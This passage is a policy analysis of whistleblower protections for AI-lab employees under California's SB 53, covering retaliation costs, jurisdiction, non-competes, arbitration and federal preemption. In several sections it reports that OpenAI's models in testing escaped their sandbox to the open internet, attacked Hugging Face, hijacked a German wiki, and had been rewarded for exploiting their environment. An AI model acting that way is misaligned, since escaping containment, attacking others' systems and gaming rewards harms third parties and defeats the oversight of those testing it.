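*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tests more directly whether employees report more when retaliation would hurt them less. American states raise unemployment benefits at different times and by different amounts, and a higher benefit makes losing a job less painful. The study compared these changes with the number of workplace safety complaints that employees filed with the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Complaints rose where benefits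 became more generous.

The timing of benefit increases has little to do with how safe any one factory is, so this is decent evidence that fear of losing income keeps people quiet. But California's maximum unemployment benefit, which has long been $450 a week, would hardly matter to an AI researcher whose shares vest at $19,000 a week. The closest protection in SB 53 is an injunction that keeps her employed and paid during the case.

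### What AI staff say about speaking up

Movchan Agency reported in October 2026 that 82% of surveyed AI workers had stayed silent about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 42% of respondents blamed fear of an industry blacklist and 40% feared losing equity.

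The 82% figure deserves some suspicion. The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so someone who didn't correct a colleague's optimistic benchmark score counts the same as someone who hid a dangerous test result. Someone who stayed quiet in a meeting might also have emailed her manager afterwards. And it is unclear how many respondents work at frontier developers. The reasons people gave are more useful than the figure, because California law addresses some much better than others. A lawsuit can recover lost equity, but it can't do much about a rival lab that quietly decides not to hire someone it considers a troublemaker.

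The evidence from closer to the frontier labs is thinner. AIWI's *AI Companies* draws on interviews with current and former employees and contractors, but doesn't give the number. It reports that a large share of interviewees did not know about or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or would make their working lives harder. One said it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures, and a former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. If that is true, employees could draw attention to themselves just by learning their rights. SB 53's duty to notify every covered employee should help, because employees won't have to ask for the information.

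AIWI probably hears disproportionately from people who distrust their employers. It is running a more careful, anonymous survey with Coventry University, open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. AIWI checks that respondents are genuine partly by asking trivial questions that only employees could answer. It does not appear to have published results yet.

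In March 2024, TIME covered a report commissioned by the US government that had already gathered the worries of people at leading AI labs. One of its co-authors said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate" (Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*). But surveys of how worried employees are provide only weak evidence of whether they are willing to report their concerns.

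Employees may also keep quiet for reasons that have little to do with punishment. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that staff may censor themselves when a model's release or a rise in the company's value rewards everyone. A researcher who delays a launch could cost her friends at the company a lot of money, and retaliation law offers no remedy if they resent her for it.

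Companies sometimes confirm suspicions that they don't welcome discussion of whistleblowing. When AIWI campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one of them sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Ambiguous dismissals probably also discourage employees from speaking up. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure had nothing to do with her objections. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation. Outsiders can't rule it out either, and her former colleagues have to decide what to believe. The September dismissals may have had a similar effect.

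### What a report could cost one researcher

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco is deciding whether to tell the Attorney General that her company has broken its safety framework. A rough calculation shows which parts of the law would matter most to her. Every figure in it is an assumption, chosen to be plausible and not drawn from data on actual cases:

- She earns a salary of $400,000 and has $3 million in shares that vest evenly over the next three years, at a constant price.
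- If she reports, there is a 25% chance that the company identifies her and fires her.
- If it fires her, she spends a year out of work. After that she either joins another lab on the same total pay or, if no lab will have her, works at a nonprofit for $250,000.
- She has a 40% chance of winning damages equal to everything she lost. The money arrives three years later than the pay it replaces, so she values it at a fifth less.
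- She has no legal costs, win or lose.

| | Another lab hires her | No lab hires her |
|---|---|---|
| Pay she loses over three years | $1.4 million | $3.7 million |
| Value to her of the possible damages | $0.45 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected loss if the company fires her | $0.95 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected loss at the moment she reports | $0.24 million | $0.63 million |

Whether a rival will hire her matters more than the lawsuit. Doubling her chance of winning to 80% would save her about $1.2 million if no lab wants her, while an offer from another lab would save her about $1.6 million. California's refusal to enforce non-competes therefore also protects whistleblowers, because it lets a rival make that offer immediately. The law doesn't require a rival to hire her, though, and the people who told Movchan they feared a blacklist evidently doubt that one would.

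A 40% chance of winning may well be too high, since complaints to the Labor Commissioner rarely succeed. A well-paid researcher can hire a better lawyer than most people who complain there, so her odds may be better than theirs. But with a 10% chance, the possible damages would be worth only $0.3 million, against a loss of $3.7 million. With a 40% chance, the $10,000 penalty adds about $3,200 to the value of her claim. If the company's shares tripled after the firing, she could lose $9.7 million, and the company's lawyers would surely dispute whether she can recover the increase.

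An injunction would change these figures more than anything else in SB 53. If a judge reinstated her after two months and she kept the job, she would still have an unpleasant workplace but would lose only about $230,000 in pay, even if no other lab would ever hire her.

Some people will report regardless of the figures. According to AIWI, Daniel Kokotajlo risked about 85% of his family's net worth to stay free to criticise OpenAI. But a safety system that relies on such people will miss most of what their colleagues see. The calculation also understates the harm to anyone with a mortgage or a visa, because they can't pay their current bills with a 40% chance of compensation several years later.

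### What a reward would add

Unlike California, the SEC offers whistleblowers a financial reward. If a tip leads to successful enforcement and sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower may receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). In 2023 the SEC paid a single whistleblower $279 million, but in the 2025 fiscal year its payments to all whistleblowers totalled only $60 million, a steep decline that Debevoise thinks closer scrutiny of claims may partly explain.

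The same formula would do little under SB 53 as it stands. A single violation carries a maximum penalty of $1 million, which would not exceed the SEC's threshold, so the researcher would get nothing. If the Attorney General instead won $12 million, the most he might get for the missing risk tiers that the Midas Project alleged in September, her reward would be between $1.2 million and $3.6 million. If she thought he had a one-in-five chance of winning, the reward would be worth between $240,000 and $720,000 to her, roughly what she stood to lose by reporting.

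So a modest reward could plausibly persuade some employees to report, and the health-care figures from Dyck and his colleagues support this. But a reward paid out of penalties requires a violation, so an evaluator who warns about a dangerous but legal release would get nothing. The reward would also attract some weak claims, which the Attorney General's office would have to spend time on. An AI employee can already seek an SEC award if her company has misled investors, and for some safety problems that may be her best option.

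### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Most people take a concern to someone inside the company first. The SEC's 2021 report to Congress found that three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards had done so. AIWI sees the same pattern in the AI and technology cases it has collected, and says that people usually went outside the company only after reporting internally had failed. In most cases, therefore, managers' response to a warning matters more than officials' response.

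Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives about the poor monitoring of new models in testing. The executives replied that the tests could not wait. The employees said that OpenAI added no further security protocols, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's republication of the New York Times article that revealed the exchange.

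More signs followed in late May, when an internal team saw models in testing reach the open internet from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. An alert in June did not stop the evaluation. These details come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, as described in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The report also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. OpenAI conceded that it had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

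The two employees gave this information in writing to executives who could have slowed the tests, and they didn't need a whistleblower law to do so. The executives decided that the schedule mattered more. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, later said that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising risks, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article.

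The executives may look worse in hindsight than they deserve. Staff at a company that large probably send many warnings, and journalists write about the ones that came true. An executive who stopped testing every time an employee raised a concern would never release anything. Still, the employees had identified the right problem, and a request for better monitoring is easier to meet than a request to cancel a model.

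SB 53's quarterly reports to directors cover concerns raised through the anonymous internal process, but not an ordinary email to an executive. If the two employees had used that process in the spring, OpenAI's directors might have read the warning before July, though they might have sided with the executives.

The employees could also have gone to the Attorney General, but there is no public sign that they did. They talked to the New York Times after the attack, although neither California whistleblower law protects disclosures to a newspaper. This had some effect, as twenty members of Congress cited the warnings a month later. According to Constantin, the lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its 31 August letter to Representative Greg Casar.

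Anonymous reporting through journalists seems to be becoming the usual route. AIWI has documented 6 named cases and 16 anonymous ones, and says that over a single year anonymous reports through journalists far outnumbered public disclosures. Such a count wouldn't include confidential reports to the Attorney General, so it doesn't prove that employees avoid him. But many insiders evidently rely more on a reporter's promise of anonymity than on the legal remedies available to them.

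### The Attorney General's subpoena

On 1 October 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that he had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI the day before, as part of his investigation into the Hugging Face attack and other incidents involving the company's models. Bonta said that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to make sure their models don't carry out or enable cyberattacks, including during testing, and that he wanted to find out whether OpenAI had failed to meet it (Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

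No insider report is known to have prompted the subpoena. Bonta's announcement doesn't mention one, and he had ample public reasons to act. The attack had been news for two months, and on 30 September OpenAI itself said it had notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models. The Times had published its story about the ignored emails the day before, but nothing suggests that the story prompted the subpoena, which would normally take longer than a day to draft.

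That silence is weak evidence that nobody came forward. Reports from covered employees are exempt from public records requests, and a sensible prosecutor would not reveal a source inside a company he was investigating. Bonta later complained that OpenAI would not give him details of every incident, which suggests that he had no insider with a full list, but he might have wanted the company's own documents for court even if he had such a source. The Attorney General's first annual summary of whistleblower reports, due in 2027, should at least show whether there were any.

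In another case, insiders' knowledge seems not to have left the company. According to Nolan, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site and the company reportedly knew for months, but the public found out from independent researchers. Someone at OpenAI could have told the Attorney General in confidence, but if anyone did, it had no visible effect.

### Whether companies behave better

*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) used records of retaliation complaints that employees had filed with the federal government under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to compare the accused companies with similar companies that faced no complaint. After the complaints, misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell at the accused companies relative to the others, and the difference lasted for at least two years.

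This is encouraging, because the companies changed their conduct rather than only punishing the employee. There are two reasons for caution. A company whose accounts are unusually bad one year will often look better the next, even without a whistleblower, though the comparison group addresses part of that problem. More importantly, an accused company knew that auditors, investors and the SEC would now read its accounts closely. An AI company accused of poor monitoring faces nobody with comparable powers and habits of inspection, and researchers have no equivalent of restated accounts to help them judge whether it improved.

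Wilde's companies had already faced a complaint. The nearest evidence for the effect of merely knowing that someone might report is *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* by Berger and Lee (2022). They compared companies that the SEC's reward programme newly exposed to paid whistleblowers with companies that similar state laws already covered, and found that the risk of accounting fraud fell at the newly exposed ones. So the prospect of a report can deter misconduct, but the main change for these companies was the reward, and California offers protection without one.

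Internal channels may do some good by themselves. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports by employees at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer material lawsuits and paid less in government fines and settlements. In a 2018 summary of the work, they estimated that a company whose use of its system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

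Frequent hotline reports may result from good management as much as they cause it, since people report more to managers who listen. Either way, outsiders should worry if a lab boasts of having received no safety reports. They currently can't check such a claim. AIWI found that no major AI company publishes how many reports it receives or what became of them, whereas 54% of the roughly 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published whistleblowing statistics. SB 53 makes large developers give their directors this sort of information, and publishing the totals would take little effort.

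OpenAI eventually did what its two employees had asked. In August it announced stronger monitoring throughout the development of its models and earlier security safeguards. According to the House Democrats, it also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company insisted the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. That may be true, but the employees had argued for better monitoring in their emails months earlier, and OpenAI acted only after its models had broken into another company's systems.

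## Whether California's reach follows the worker or the sale

The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring had California's protection only if they worked in California. A colleague who sent the same email from London or New York would have had to rely on other law. A state has workforce-based leverage over a company when the company's employees live and work there. California's therefore depends on how many of the people who see dangers are in the state, and on whether their employers can avoid its law by contract. Neither factor matters much to sales-based leverage, which a state has because a company wants to sell or deploy its products there.

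### Where the staff are

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000, according to a Financial Times report that Fortune (2026) summarised. It also had more than a million square feet of offices in San Francisco. In July, The Information's organisation chart (Palazzolo, *OpenAI*) still put headcount at roughly 4,500, although the job-tracking site TrueUp puts it at 7,000.

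OpenAI doesn't appear to publish how many of its employees work in each city, so there are only rough estimates. Unify, which makes software for sales teams, counts 1,767 in San Francisco, 244 in New York, 108 in Seattle and 92 in London. Its total of about 2,700 clearly leaves out many employees, but two-thirds of those it counts are in San Francisco. Job openings are similarly concentrated. Of the 728 that TrueUp listed, 72% were in the Bay Area, with 11% each in New York and Seattle.

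Anthropic has roughly 5,300 employees (Fox Business' *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, 2026). Its principal offices are in San Francisco, according to the *Form S-1* (2026) it filed before selling shares to the public. But it is growing quickly elsewhere. By April it had more than 200 people in London, about 60 of them AI safety researchers (Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion*, 2026), and its new office there has room for 800 (City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub*).

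In January the company was also looking for 250,000 to 450,000 square feet of office space in Manhattan, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Seeks New Manhattan Office Space in NYC Expansion* (2026). At 200 square feet per employee, that is enough for 1,250 to 2,250 people. Anthropic (2025) has announced offices in Paris and Munich too, and said its staff in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had tripled in a year.

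Of these, the London safety researchers matter most to California's leverage. Sixty people are barely 1% of Anthropic's staff, but safety teams are small, so they could be a sizeable share of those doing the work that SB 53's whistleblower chapter concerns.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and a large group of researchers in Mountain View. Meta runs its AI work mainly from Menlo Park but also has researchers in New York, Seattle, London and Paris. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, report company-wide staff numbers, so outsiders can't easily tell what share of their AI researchers California law protects.

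xAI's number is also unclear, because its parent, SpaceX, reports a single total of over 22,000 employees, most of whom presumably work on rockets and satellites. But SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026) is unusually specific about where the AI researchers are. The engineers who design and train Grok work in Palo Alto, which the company chose "to attract and retain top AI research talent". SpaceX has its headquarters in Texas and its AI data centres in Tennessee and Mississippi, yet it still tells investors that it needs an office in Silicon Valley to hire the people who build its models. This is better evidence of California's leverage than a count of headquarters, because it suggests that the researchers are harder to move than the company.

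### The place of work

LawAI writes that California's whistleblower rules cover only employees whose contracts come under California law. That is roughly right, but an employer can't decide this just by naming another state in the contract, because California judges look mainly at where the person works.

In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona had trained Oracle's customers in several states, including California. Over about three years, one of them worked 110 days in California, another 74 and the third 20. The Supreme Court of California held that the state's overtime law covered the full days and weeks they worked there. But it refused to apply California's unfair competition law to the overtime they worked in other states, even though the decision not to pay for it was made mainly at Oracle's headquarters, which were then in California.

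*Ward v. United Airlines* (2020) was about the pay slips of pilots and flight attendants, who often don't do most of their work in any one state. The court held that California's pay-slip rules apply to employees who do most of their work in California. If employees don't do most of their work in any one state, the rules apply if they are based in California, meaning that they report for work there. United's headquarters were in Chicago, but this made no difference.

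Both cases were about pay, and judges decide each statute's reach separately, so it is somewhat uncertain whether a Seattle engineer could sue under California law if her managers in San Francisco decided to fire her for whistleblowing. Some federal trial judges have let people outside California sue under its discrimination law when the decision was made there, and she could argue that whistleblower law should work the same way. *Sullivan* suggests that she might lose, since Oracle's decision at headquarters wasn't enough for California law to apply in that case.

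Devin Kim's case against xAI doesn't have this difficulty. According to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, Kim lived in Mountain View and worked in Palo Alto, where xAI had its own headquarters. SpaceX's Texas address doesn't take him outside section 1102.5. It probably doesn't get the case into federal court either, because that usually requires the company and the person suing it to be from different states, and xAI and Kim were both Californian.

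If Kim had done the same job from xAI's site in Memphis, he would probably have had to rely on Tennessee's whistleblower statute. That law protects an employee only if her refusal to stay silent about illegal activity was the sole reason for her firing. Under California's section 1102.5, Kim needs to show only that his reports contributed to his firing.

Remote staff raise the same question. About 7% of the OpenAI openings that TrueUp listed were remote. An engineer working from home in Oakland for an Austin company probably has California's protection, but one working from home in Austin for a San Francisco company probably doesn't. The answer is less clear for someone who spends three days a week at home in Nevada and two in a San Francisco office. *Ward* suggests that Nevada's law would apply, but a judge might treat an incident entirely in San Francisco differently.

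SB 53's rule on notices for remote staff shows that legislators expected some covered employees to work outside the office, but it doesn't show that they meant to protect people in other states. An employee in Austin who gets the notice could easily assume she has rights she can't enforce.

### What staff in other places have instead

Losing California's protection doesn't always leave an employee worse off. Britain's Employment Rights Act protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, with no minimum number of casualties, and its definition of a worker includes many contractors. The Act also covers breaches of foreign law. A safety researcher in Anthropic's London office who reasonably believes that the company is breaking its Californian safety framework is therefore protected if she tells her manager. Telling California's Attorney General would be riskier, because British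 law sets stricter conditions for reporting to anyone other than her employer or a regulator on an official list.

A pre-training engineer who warns about a danger that breaks no law would usually be better protected in Anthropic's Manhattan office than in San Francisco, because New York's section 740 is broader than California's law.

Leaving for a rival is harder in London and New York than in California, because English and New York judges enforce non-competes they consider reasonable. Washington state has so far allowed them for highly paid staff, including almost any AI researcher in Seattle. So if developers shift research from San Francisco to London or New York, many of their staff will gain better protection for warnings but lose some of their freedom to join a competitor. The new offices are therefore a bigger concern for people who see that freedom as California's strongest source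 of leverage than for those who care mainly about whistleblowing.

### Contracts that choose another state's law

Suppose SpaceX gave its Palo Alto engineers contracts that put every dispute under Texas law and in Texas courts. Section 925 of the California Labor Code would let the engineers void those terms and have their cases decided in California. It forbids employers to require, as a condition of employment, that someone who mainly lives and works in California take a dispute that arose there to another state or give up the protection of California law. The court can also order the employer to pay the employee's lawyers' fees. The section applies to contracts made, changed or extended in 2017 or later.

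Section 925 does not protect an employee whose own lawyer negotiated the clause choosing the law or the court, and this exception could affect some AI researchers. Few workers hire a lawyer before accepting a job, but a researcher with an offer worth tens of millions of dollars probably should. Her lawyer needs to know about the exception and have the clause removed, or she may have weaker rights than a colleague who signed without a lawyer.

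### A non-compete from another state

Read literally, section 16600.5 would free a researcher from a New York or London non-compete as soon as she took a job in San Francisco, but *DraftKings v. Hermalyn* (2024) shows why she shouldn't rely on that reading.

Michael Hermalyn lived in New Jersey and worked for DraftKings, a betting company based in Boston. In 2023 he signed a one-year non-compete under Massachusetts law. In February 2024 he left for a competitor, Fanatics, and moved to California to run its Los Angeles office. He asked a California court to declare the non-compete void. DraftKings sued him in federal court in Massachusetts, where a judge barred him from competing with DraftKings anywhere in the United States for a year.

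The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the order. Massachusetts courts set aside the law named in a contract only if another state has a "materially greater" interest in the dispute. Hermalyn argued that California did, because of its long-standing policy against non-competes. The judges accepted that California had an interest, but found that Massachusetts did too, because DraftKings was based there and would feel the harm there. They also refused to exempt California from the order.

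Massachusetts courts sometimes apply California law. In *Oxford Global Resources v. Hernandez* (2018), the state's highest court did so for an employee who had signed his contract and worked in California, even though the contract specified Massachusetts law. Hermalyn, by contrast, came to California after he had broken his contract.

California's courts can't do much for someone in Hermalyn's position. They may declare the non-compete void, but in *Advanced Bionics v. Medtronic* (2002) the Supreme Court of California held that a trial judge should not have barred a company from pursuing its non-compete case in Minnesota. A researcher could then face contradictory rulings from two courts, and disobeying the one against her could put her in contempt.

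California's ban reliably protects people who move between two labs in the state, but it is much less reliable for people those labs recruit from elsewhere. A Google DeepMind researcher in London who wants to join Anthropic in San Francisco may well have to wait until her non-compete ends. This weakens California's ability to attract talent, but the thousands of staff already there can threaten to leave just as credibly.

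### How arbitration takes a case out of court

An employee who has all of California's rights may still never get to use them in front of a jury, because many employers have new staff sign agreements to take disputes to a private arbitrator. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires judges to enforce these agreements, and the US Supreme Court has applied it to most employment contracts since *Circuit City Stores v. Adams* (2001).

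In 2019, California passed AB 51, which would have stopped employers from making arbitration of Labor Code claims a condition of employment. A federal appeals court ruled in *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023) that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode it. A state can still refuse to enforce a particular arbitration agreement for reasons that would invalidate any contract, such as gross unfairness, but it can't adopt rules that single out arbitration.

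If an employee sues for retaliation and the company produces an arbitration agreement, the judge decides whether the agreement is valid and, if so, sends the claim to the arbitrator. The employee keeps her rights under section 1102.5. *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000) requires a neutral arbitrator who can award whatever a court could, and requires the employer to pay the costs unique to arbitration. For the employee herself, this may be a good way to get compensated.

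The public loses more from arbitration, because much of what outsiders know about Kim's warnings comes from a complaint he filed in open court. If xAI had got the dispute into arbitration before he filed it, its critics might never have heard about the report on racial bias. Companies defend arbitration as quicker and cheaper, and it often is, but a company that fears embarrassment has another reason to want it.

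California's Code of Civil Procedure lets an employee who signed an arbitration agreement ask a judge for a temporary injunction if the arbitrator's eventual decision might otherwise come too late to help. That would preserve part of the quickest remedy in SB 53, though probably not its full strength. The agreement doesn't bind the Attorney General, who never signed it. In 2023 a California appeals court let the state's lawsuits against Uber and Lyft go ahead for that reason, despite the drivers' arbitration agreements.

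Congress has also let employees of listed companies who suffer retaliation for reporting fraud under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act stay in court, even if they signed an arbitration agreement. Anthropic's staff gained that right when the company went public in November 2026, and it applies in New York as well as San Francisco. The right helps them only if the safety problem they report also involves deceiving investors.

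### The federal threat to state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened in the order to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws the administration considered onerous.

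An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a federal agency using power that Congress gave it, or a court ruling that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, but leave them free to enforce laws that apply to everyone.

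AI companies have helped make the case for federal control. Leading AI executives met Trump at the end of September 2026, while Governor Newsom was deciding which AI bills to sign, to endorse an approach that relies on industry self-regulation, according to WilmerHale. Congress does not appear to have passed any law overriding state AI rules since then. SB 53 remains in force, and New York is already registering developers under its own act. But a ban on state AI rules could reappear in almost any large bill, so protections that depend on SB 53 are less secure than other protections.

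### What would survive without SB 53

The text the House passed in 2025 covered state laws "regulating artificial intelligence models" and AI systems. Neither section 1102.5 nor section 16600 would plausibly have counted, since both apply far beyond AI. SpaceX's account of its legal risks similarly lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as AI legislation, but places employment law among the "technology-agnostic" rules that also apply to AI companies.

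SB 53's whistleblower chapter is in more danger, and would be an obvious target under a ban on state regulation of AI development. It applies only to companies that have trained a model above a certain size, so a judge could easily see it as a law about AI. Its defenders could argue that it belongs to the Labor Code and regulates employers, not models.

A carelessly broad federal law could threaten even section 1102.5. Airline whistleblowers have already faced this problem. In 1978, Congress barred states from enforcing laws "related to" airlines' prices, routes and services. In *Botz v. Omni Air International* (2002), a federal appeals court held that this blocked a flight attendant's claim under Minnesota's general whistleblower statute, because her refusal to fly a shift she thought unsafe could affect service. Other appeals courts disagreed, and the same court abandoned its view in *Watson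 v. Air Methods* (2017), but for those fifteen years airline whistleblowers fired in the states it covers had a much weaker case. If Congress overrode every state law "related to" AI development, AI companies' lawyers would certainly argue that this blocked state whistleblower claims too.

Even a narrow federal law would make section 1102.5 less useful, because it would usually be legal again for a company to break its safety framework. An engineer could still report that the company had misled consumers or investors, but she would struggle to find a violation if the company skipped a safety test that nobody had made claims about.

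Congress might instead replace SB 53 with federal safety duties. Section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal statutes, so California law would protect an engineer in San Francisco who reported a breach of the new rules from the day they took effect, unless Congress expressly removed that protection. California would therefore still protect many of the people best placed to say whether AI developers follow the rules, even though it no longer wrote them.

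### What sales-based rules can do

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the audit requirement as a first for any state. The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is, and places its heaviest duties on the most capable models.

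| | California's employment law | RAISE Act and SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can require | No retaliation, no non-competes, an internal reporting channel | Safety frameworks, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits | Testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports |
| Whom it reaches | Employers of people who work in California | Large developers that do business in the state | Developers that offer a model in the EU |
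| How a company avoids it | Employ those people elsewhere | Give up the state's market | Withhold the model from Europe, or release it there later |
| Whether it works before release | Yes, if an employee notices a danger and may report it | Partly, through the framework and audits | Partly, through early notification and testing |

SB 53 belongs on both sides of this comparison. Its duties to publish a framework and report incidents don't depend on having employees in California, but its whistleblower chapter is employment law, so it depends on where employees work. If Anthropic moved its safety team to London, it would still have to publish a safety framework under SB 53, but California would no longer protect the researchers who could tell whether the company followed it.

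The Constitution gives states considerable freedom to regulate what companies sell. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. An AI developer challenging a safety rule would have to argue that it burdens trade between states far more than the pork rule does. Moving its researchers out of California wouldn't help, because the rule would apply to what the company sells there.

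A developer could avoid New York's law by leaving the market, but hardly any large developer could afford to give up New York. Withdrawal is more realistic in Europe, where companies do hold products back. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. SpaceX likewise tells investors that conflicting rules may force it to limit or change its AI features in particular markets. Holding back or changing a product is a way to avoid rules about what the product does. It works less well against a duty to publish a safety framework, because the company has to describe how it manages the risks of its most capable models, and it can't keep one safety team for New York and another for everyone else.

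Sales-based rules can also carry much larger fines. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. New York can impose at most $1 million for a first violation, the same maximum as California under SB 53.

These rules are weak before a sale. The EU AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, which could be months before release. But officials learn very little from the notice beyond the fact that a large model exists, and would probably not find out if it had tried to escape its test environment.

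OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and some of the worst dangers could come from models that a company never sells. A developer might keep its most capable model for its own researchers, to help build the next one. A law that depends on a sale would then hardly apply. SB 53's confidential summaries of internal risks cover part of this gap, but officials would still need employees who use the model every day to tell them if a summary was wrong. Employees in California would have at least some protection if they did.

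This is the best argument for workforce-based leverage, though a protected whistleblower report can't make the company turn the model off. Requiring that would take a law about the model itself, and most existing laws reach a company through its products.

California's whistleblower law may also support another state's AI law, because section 1102.5 protects reports of a violation of a "state or federal statute" and does not expressly limit this to California's statutes. If OpenAI missed New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, an engineer in San Francisco who told New York's officials could plausibly claim California's protection, though a judge might read the section as covering only California's own statutes. She would have no such claim under section 1102.5 if OpenAI had broken only a European rule.
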